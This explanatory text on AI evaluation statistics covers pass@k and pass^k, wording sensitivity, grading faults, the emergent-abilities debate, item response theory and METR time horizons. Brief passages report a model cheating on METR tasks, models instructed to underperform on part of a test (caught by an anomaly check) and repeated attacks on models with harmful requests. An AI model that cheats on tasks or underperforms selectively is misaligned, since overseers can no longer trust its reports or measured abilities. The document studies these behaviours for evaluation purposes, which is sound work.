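Small numbers of attempts cause a similar problem within a single task. Suppose a system passes a task on three attempts out of five. Squaring 3/5 gives a pass^2 of 36%, but this is too high on average, because it amounts to drawing two attempts with replacement and sometimes counting one lucky attempt twice. The unbiased method looks at all ten pairs of different attempts. Both attempts pass in three of those pairs, so the estimate is 30%. At least one passes in nine of the ten, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. (Pass@k always rises as k grows, which matters for claims about sudden abilities.)

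Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, used all three measures to examine what training had done to a model called Qwen-3.8-27b. They compared the original model with a version that had gone through reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The test, Thinkingbox, consists of 507 office tasks in five lines of business. The mean pass rate rose in all five:

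| Business | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% |

Pass@5 hardly changed, pass@20 was almost the same for both versions, and the 95% intervals for both differences included zero. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 went up. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and enabled it to solve few new ones. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because an interval that includes zero is also consistent with a modest gain. They note that a few previously unsolved tasks may have become solvable.

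The averages also obscure changes on individual tasks, where the observed pass rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are due to luck, but 164 were statistically significant, and luck alone would produce about 25 significant changes among 507 tasks. A customer whose work resembles the tasks on which the pass rate fell would get worse results by switching to the new version, even though it scores higher in every line of business.

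### The same questions in other words

All of these attempts used one fixed wording for each task. Users phrase the same request in many ways, and Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how much the wording matters. They took questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model rephrase them, for example by reordering clauses or adopting a more casual tone. They dropped rewordings that were nearly identical to the original and kept the others only if separate AI models judged that the meaning was unchanged. This left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, usually with 7 to 10 wordings each. Between 18 and 21 models then answered every wording.

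The clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the median model:

- 64% of the questions that it failed in the original wording had at least one other wording that it passed.
- 28% of those failures became passes under a majority of the wordings.
- 18% of the questions that it passed in the original wording had at least one other wording that it failed.

The failures look much less stable than the successes, but they are far less common. The median score was 94%. The median share of questions that a model passed under every wording was 78%, and the median share that it passed under at least one was 98%. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about passes that a different wording would have turned into failures. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the median score was 49%, with 19% of questions passed under every wording and 77% under at least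 one.

Some of these flips may have nothing to do with wording. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K run with four of the models, 1% to 2% of outcomes changed, even though the models answered at temperature 0. A few rewordings may also have altered the question. Human annotators disagreed with the AI judges on 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. With six rewordings per question, a fault rate of 2.3% would leave about one question in eight with at least one faulty version. The 18% could therefore be somewhat too high, although some of the annotators' objections were probably mistakes and a model can pass a faulty version anyway.

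A smaller experiment separates wording from chance more cleanly. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording, at a temperature that allows ordinary random variation. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two different wordings disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording. Qwen-3 8B, for example, gave one right and one wrong answer to the same TruthfulQA wording in 6.6% of pairs, and to two different wordings in 17.2%. (The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right, so there was almost nothing to flip.)

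When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts at a question over five wordings instead of using one wording, the chance of at least one pass rose by 1 to 10 points, and the chance of passing all five (pass^5) fell by up to 11 points. Measuring pass^5 with a single wording therefore overstates how dependable a system will be for people who phrase things differently. Using several wordings doesn't have to take more attempts. On most of the benchmarks, testing half the questions in two wordings each estimated the average score about as precisely as testing all of them in one wording.

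Rewording had little effect on the scores because it acted mainly like random error. Some questions were easier than usual in their original wording and others were harder, so most of the effect cancelled out. The models ranked in almost the same order whether Faghih and colleagues used the original wording or the average over all wordings.

Some models with similar average scores differed in how consistently they passed reworded versions of the same task. Among 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other, about half swapped rank depending on whether a model had to pass all five wordings or only one. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but LLaMA-3 8B scored 10 points higher when all five wordings had to be right and 9 points lower when one was enough.

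A model's score can even rise while its answers become less consistent. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, its MMLU score rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it got right under every wording fell by 4.4 points. Many of the models in these experiments are small or several generations old, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's leading systems.

### Errors that no number of tasks removes

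Regrading takes less work than the other experiments because evaluators can often reuse answers they have already collected. It has also produced some of the largest changes in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. The largest benchmark, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, so the standard error is below 0.3 points if the questions are independent.

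Evaluators commonly score such questions in one of two ways. They let the model write an answer and have a program search the text for the chosen letter, or they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options without having it write anything. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it wrote its answers and 86.6% by probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% in writing and 59.2% by probability. The choice of method therefore determines which model looks far better at cybersecurity. No single correction would convert one kind of score into the other, because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Berriche and colleagues regard neither method as generally correct.

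Other problems in the audit were plain mistakes:

- The official settings for RedSage-Bench stop the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 begins by reasoning and reached a line break before it gave an answer, so its outputs were empty. Removing the rule, leaving room for the reasoning and stripping it out before grading raised its score by 85.9 points.
- SecEval allowed five tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the correct options. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
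- A task in CTI-Bench left unreadable answers out of the calculation. Gemma-4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100%. Counting all the questions gives 0.2%.

Each of these faults affected a model in the same way on nearly every question, so a longer test would have reproduced the wrong score more precisely. Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks under one common set of rules. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. To check whether the selection of questions could explain these moves, they redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every move of that size kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. The results show that the old rankings depended on the rules. The new rankings are not necessarily right either, because the common rules include debatable choices, such as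 using an AI judge to read the answers.

The harness can matter about as much for a leading model on a prominent test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% in a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare models, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what the model can do with software built for it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the standard harness would credit Astra with a gain that came partly from the software.

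Faults in the tasks can be harder to spot because they look like failures by the system. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the full set. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Because OpenAI selected problems with many failures, that share doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, on which a working repair can still get a 0. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. These two errors don't reliably cancel, and a model that passes a problem with faulty tests may have done so because it memorized the original repair.

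Auditors find such faults by reading individual attempts. Wu and colleagues read all 315 failed runs in two areas of their teamwork test and found that 19 had failed because of a grading error. They corrected these before calculating the scores. Reading only the failed runs can't uncover runs that passed by mistake, which can be common. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

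An agent of that kind would be perfectly consistent but unable to book a flight. It would pass the same tasks on every attempt, even if the customer's request were reworded, so its mean pass rate, pass@20 and pass^20 would all be 38%. Caban makes the same point about graders, who can agree completely about a conversation with a simulated customer even if real customers behave differently. In one experiment he describes, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which AI model played the customer.

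Repeating a test shows how stable a score is under the conditions the evaluator varied. To learn whether the score means an agent can handle bookings, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as how well the tested agents serve real travellers.

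## Experiments on apparently sudden abilities

A grading rule can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose Tarn's developers train models of increasing size. The smaller ones never repair a whole workbook, but the largest fully repairs most workbooks. The largest may have a skill that the others lack entirely. Or skill may rise steadily with size, and the smaller models get no credit because they always leave at least one fault. Researchers have argued over these explanations since 2022, and experiments have found cases of both.

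### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured a model's size by the computing power used to train it or by its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested changes, but Google later scored well above chance by scaling up its PaLM model without those changes.

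The claim was that these jumps are sharp and could not have been forecast from the results of smaller models. If harmless abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones could too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Small test sets and gaps between model sizes made the effect worse. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement, but they thought this explanation was incomplete.

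### How steady progress turns into a jump

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent. The model passes only if every step is right, which happens with probability q^L. For a task with ten steps:

| Chance of getting a step right (q) | Average number of steps right | Chance of passing the task (q¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
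| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

A grader who gives partial credit sees the model go from 5 steps to 8, 9 and 9.9. A grader who accepts only complete answers sees almost nothing, then a rise from 11% to 90% while the number of correct steps grows by less than a quarter. (Pass^k follows the same formula, so demanding ten passes in a row also makes progress look steeper.)

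On a test with too few tasks, a model with a low pass rate will often score zero. At q = 0.5 the true pass rate is 1 in 1,024, so a model has a 91% chance of passing none of 100 tasks and a 38% chance of passing none of 1,000. It would need about 3,070 tasks to have a 95% chance of passing at least one. A model with q = 0.3 would almost certainly score zero on the 100-task test too, so a plot of the two scores would usually show no progress, even though the model with q = 0.5 passes about 165 times as often.

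Gaps between model sizes can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models from OpenAI, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times as big as the next one, so any improvement between those two sizes appears on a chart as a single step.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real steps are not independent, and use the formula only to explain the general shape of the curves. If a model's steps always succeeded or failed together, a model with q = 0.5 would pass half of its tasks instead of the one in a thousand predicted by assuming independence, and the pass rate would rise exactly as smoothly as q.

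### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from the four GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, performance on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of pieces of text that must be changed to correct an answer, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance would explain. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as q^L predicts.

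Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. If large models really gain abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under most reasonable scoring rules. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 rules. More than 92% of them came from two rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the option the model rates most likely is correct and 0 otherwise. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. In a more direct check, they rescored the LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

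Finally, the researchers deliberately created apparent jumps in ability in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Networks that read handwritten digits improved steadily with size. When the researchers counted a set of digits as correct only if the network read every digit correctly, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with reconstructed images by counting only those whose error fell below a fixed limit.

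The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a convincing jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps reported in language models. The arithmetic results are better evidence that they did, although they cover only two tasks and four models. Schaeffer and colleagues call the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible" for the reported jumps, but they also write that language models may still have emergent abilities.

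### When partial credit measures something else

Giving partial credit is the natural way to remove an artificial jump in scores, provided that the credit reflects real progress towards the task. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question whether edit distance does this for arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one wrong digit and gets most of the credit, though it is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to almost 100% looks small. This is a fair criticism regarding the size of the jump, but it doesn't affect the finding that the smaller models scored above zero.

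A less obvious problem is that the Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at picking the correct answer. On a question with four options, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose a small model gives 100% probability to one option picked at random. It scores 0 when it is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1² + 1² = 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A slightly larger model that also has no information about the answers gives each option 25% and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half the small model's average.

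Something similar happened when Wei and colleagues measured how much probability LaMDA models gave to the right answers on three multiple-choice tasks. This measure improved steadily with model size even while accuracy stayed near chance. But the wrong answers also gained on the same measure, because larger models made less extreme predictions. The results for right and wrong answers separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. The steady improvement is therefore weak evidence that the smaller LaMDA models were already partway to the ability.

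*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the same point on saved copies of models from different stages of training. On two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the models began to improve only once their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in general, had fallen below a certain value. The turning point appeared whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but only to the level of a guess that gives every option equal probability.

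Wei and colleagues had themselves rescored three tasks with written answers under several partial-credit rules, and the jumps remained. This doesn't settle whether the abilities appeared suddenly, because a partial-credit score can still be far from proportional to a model's error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a simulation that ROUGE-L-Sum, a common partial-credit rule for text, drops steeply when the error rate per token rises from only 5% to 10%.

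A jump in complete answers can matter even if the steps behind it improved gradually. A customer whose budget has ten faults can't use a workbook in which Tarn has repaired only eight, so the change from q = 0.9 to q = 0.99 turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. The same is true of a long cyberattack that fails if any step fails. Evaluators can use the smooth measure to forecast such a change and the all-or-nothing score to tell when it has happened.

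### Training the same model many times

Most charts of ability against model size use one trained model per size. A number called the seed determines the random values a model starts with and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly with different seeds to see how much their abilities varied.

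The experiments used 250 seeds per model size for a counting task and 200 for an addition task. In the addition task, models trained on examples up to length 35 and were then tested on length 40. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to handle longer sums and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

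An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a successful run always scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

Training one model per size will probably show a leap from 5% to 90% at some size, which depends partly on luck. Averaging many runs gives a gentle rise, but no individual model scores close to averages such as 39% or 56%. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that produced a sharp jump across sizes and another that produced an almost straight line.

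The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. So all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. There was also a real threshold. Successful runs at addition appeared quite suddenly once the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer (the parts of a model that pick out which earlier pieces of text to use). Most runs still failed at that size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

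Two further experiments used language. In one, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and made 80 copies, each with its last layer reset differently. They trained the copies again on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them learned the format. A model three times the size learned it every time with the 10% mixture. The copies also formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. Much of the apparent breakthrough on MMLU therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

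The other experiment trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model must move "does", the main verb's auxiliary, rather than "doesn't", the first auxiliary in the sentence. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each applied one rule consistently. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule, their average would also have been 70%, and a chart of averages would have shown no change between three layers and six.

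An average over random seeds can fall while successful models improve. On the counting task, making the models wider lowered the average score over part of the range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same kind of luck within a training run. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and tested ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

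The probability that a model gave to the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Copies from that stage of training are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change was quick but not necessarily instantaneous. At the same time, attention heads that had spread their attention evenly began to locate the previous occurrence of a number and copy what came after it. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the copy from just before the rise, that copy gained most of the improvement. This is much stronger evidence of a real change than the shape of a curve, because it identifies what changed and shows that the change was enough to produce most of the gain.

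The experiments tested simple skills in small models. Nobody trains a leading model two hundred times, so the experiments can't show how often chance determines what such a model learns.

### How averaging can hide jumps

Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single prompts because different examples of the same skill emerged at slightly different times. Combining many examples into one score blurs those differences, and combining many skills blurs them much more.

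Suppose there are a hundred equally common kinds of spreadsheet fault, and Tarn learns each kind overnight, going from never repairing it to always repairing it. If it learns one kind per night, its score rises by one point a night from 0% to 100%, so the score looks gradual even though Tarn learned each kind suddenly. But if sixty of the kinds depend on one skill, such as following references between sheets, the score jumps by 60 points on the night Tarn learns that skill. A broad score therefore jumps only when many tasks change together, as they did in the MMLU experiment because of the multiple-choice format.

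Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed two sets of public results, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This is good evidence against sudden leaps in broad scores across the whole population of models. It provides little evidence about individual skills, because models that differ in design and training would reach the same threshold at different sizes, and because each benchmark mixes many skills.

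Earlier researchers had noticed that when models get k attempts per problem, the average failure rate falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to k^−b for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem should fall much faster. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is exactly (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k.

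The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Take three problems with success rates of 50%, 5% and 0.5% per attempt. Their failure rates after k attempts are:

| Attempts (k) | Easy problem | Hard problem | Very hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 61% | 20% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

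Each problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost always solved over a limited range of attempts. The average declines slowly up to 100 attempts, because each time an easier problem is solved, a harder one is still unsolved. After that, no harder problems remain and the average falls sharply.

With enough very hard problems the slow decline continues. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

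∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

The average failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999, which is close to a power law with b = 1. The 2025 paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law for large k exactly when the number of problems with success rates near p varies as p^(b−1) for p close to zero. With b = 1/2, more problems are nearly impossible, and cutting the failures to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

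Real data fit this account. The data came from Pythia's attempts at 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to get several leading models of the time to comply with 159 harmful requests. The paper plots −log(pass@k), which nearly equals the failure rate when the failure rate is small. Individual problems and requests followed the exponential pattern, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was one of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

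Allowing more attempts can also make a model appear to have gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost always fail when given one attempt (k = 1) but will probably succeed at least once when given 1,000 (k = 1,000).

### When a jump is evidence of a new ability

The dispute has narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also occur in continuous measures during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes at the same time in several such measures, including word length and vocabulary. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The main open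 question is which changes in behaviour come from changes inside the model. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have examined this for only a handful of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the measure, the subset of tasks and the wording of prompts change, and if someone can identify a mechanism. Evaluators outside an AI company can rarely inspect the mechanism, but they can often use the outcomes and the model's answers to check the other conditions.

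Suppose the old version of Tarn completely repairs 11% of workbooks with ten faults each, and the new version 90%. The team regrades the same workbooks fault by fault. If the old version repaired 80% of faults of every kind and the new one repairs 99%, then q¹⁰, where q is the share of faults repaired, accounts for the whole jump. Tarn could already repair these faults and has become much more dependable. The team can truthfully advertise that Tarn now completely repairs most workbooks, but not that it has learned to do something new.

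The regrading might instead show that the old version repaired 91% of faults and the new one 99%. If q were 0.91 for every fault, about 39% of the old version's workbooks should have passed. Only 11% did, so the faults can't all have been equally hard. Sorting them by kind, the team finds that the old version almost always repaired nine of the ten, but repaired circular references, where two cells each depend on the other, only 11% of the time. The new version repairs those 90% of the time. Partial credit made the change look small because it averaged this large improvement with nine kinds of fault that had little room to improve. The team can test whether the new version is better at repairing circular references by writing a few hundred new workbooks, each with a circular reference as its only fault, and giving both versions the same number of attempts.

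## Ability scales fitted to the records of many models

Tarn's team compared two versions of one system and found that circular references were hard. With results from hundreds of systems, an evaluator can estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every system in a single calculation. The two scales people cite most in arguments about the pace of AI come from such calculations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports ability in hours, and Epoch AI reports it in points.

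### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Both scales build on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. A common version gives the chance that a system passes a task as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's latent ability, an unobserved quantity that the evaluator infers from outcomes. Each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

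A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. If the task's discrimination, a, is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a system two units above passes 88%. If a = 3, a system one unit above passes 95% of the time, and a system one unit below passes 5%. A task with high discrimination therefore separates systems just above its difficulty from those just below. When a is close to zero, strong and weak systems pass about equally often. This may happen because the instructions are so vague that success depends mostly on chance.

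A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the recorded passes and fails as probable as possible. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Moving the zero point by adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty, for instance, changes no prediction. Evaluators usually fix both by convention, for example by giving the average model an ability of 0.

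Suppose Tarn and another system, Fen, attempt the same ten workbooks, all of difficulty 0, and each repairs six. Other systems' records show that five of the workbooks discriminate sharply (a = 2) and five poorly (a = 0.5).

| System | Sharp workbooks repaired | Blunt workbooks repaired | Percentage | Passes weighted by a | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 4 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 9 | 0.57 |
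| Fen | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 60% | 2 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 | −0.05 |

The most likely ability is the θ at which the expected weighted total, 10σ(2θ) + 2.5σ(0.5θ), equals the observed total. For the next sharp workbook, the formula gives Tarn a 76% chance of passing and Fen 48%, although both passed the same percentage of workbooks. With only ten workbooks, each ability estimate has a standard error of about half a unit, so the gap between them could be luck.

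When systems attempt the same tasks, how much a pass counts depends only on the task's discrimination, not its difficulty. If all ten workbooks had the same discrimination, Tarn and Fen would get the same ability even if Tarn had repaired the six hardest and Fen the six easiest. Tarn would also have failed the four easiest, and those failures would cancel any extra credit for repairing harder workbooks.

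Difficulty matters when systems attempt different tasks. Suppose Tarn repairs 60% of a set with difficulty 2, Fen repairs 60% of a set with difficulty 0, and a = 1 throughout. Since σ(0.4) is about 60%, Tarn's ability is 2.4 and Fen's is 0.4. On workbooks of difficulty 1 that neither has seen, the formula predicts that Tarn will repair 80% and Fen 35%.

Jo and Wilson argue that the percentage defines capability as average performance on a set of questions that all count as equally informative, while the fitted ability is a trait that has a value only relative to the assumed formula and the estimated properties of the questions. In their experiment with seven open models, a Qwen model was equally accurate on questions about word categories and questions about sarcasm, but its fitted ability was lower on the sarcasm questions because they were easier. A firm that wants to know how many workbooks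 like these Tarn will repair needs the percentage, but someone comparing systems that took different tests needs something like the fitted ability.

The fit can also be used to shorten tests and detect unusual patterns of results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 items. The information an item gives about a model is proportional to a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing and zero when the result is certain. They could estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks from about ten items by always choosing the most informative item next. They also looked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items and passing hard ones. When they instructed models to behave differently on only part of a test, this check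 caught at least 80% of the cases, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

Discrimination is hard to estimate, however, because AI tests have many items and few test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the second. Assuming that extreme values are unlikely raised this to 68%.

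### METR's time horizon

METR takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of from AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in expert human time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Human experts do the tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
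2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and each attempt gets a 1 or a 0.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of passing to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

The original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 commentary, describes 66 single-step jobs at one end that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and research problems at the other on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

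If h is the horizon and t the human time for a task, the curve is

P(pass) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

This is the item response formula with log₂ h as the ability, log₂ t as the difficulty and β as the slope. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. For an invented agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Doublings below the horizon | Chance of passing |
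|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 97% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. σ(x) reaches 0.8 at x = ln 4, or about 1.39, and dividing by the slope of 0.7 gives about two doublings, so the task must be a quarter as long as the 50% horizon of 8 hours. For 99% reliability, it would have to be 6.6 doublings shorter, or about 5 minutes long. If the slope were 1.4, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would be about 4 hours. The higher reliability levels are therefore more relevant to anyone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it, though the curve is least certain at its ends.

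All these hours are human working time, and the agent may need much less. An agent with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a person for a working day, because it would fail half of the 8-hour tasks even if they were all like METR's.

### How much the hours depend on thin data

In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that people often guessed the human times for those instead of measuring them. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an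 upper limit. He concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

For example, suppose an agent's horizon were estimated from only four 16-hour tasks, with the slope known to be 0.7. Two passes would put the horizon at 16 hours, three at 48 hours and one at 5.4 hours, so a single outcome changes the estimate by a factor of three. Shorter tasks also help determine a real curve, but they add less and less information once the agent passes nearly all of them. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

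The estimates also depend on METR's choice of tasks and statistical method. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, using a new set of tasks, and most of the new values lay within the old intervals. In March, it published a correction to its statistical method that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6.

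A scoring rule made a far bigger difference in June. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting such an attempt as a fail assumes the model could not do the task, though it might have managed it honestly. Counting it as a pass credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving it out discards a result, possibly on one of the few long tasks that matter most. METR said its figures for the model were not robust.

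The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. If the testers were twice as slow as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time a horizon takes to double would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. If people overestimated the long tasks so that each true doubling looked like 1.25 doublings, a measured doubling time of four months would mean a true one of five.

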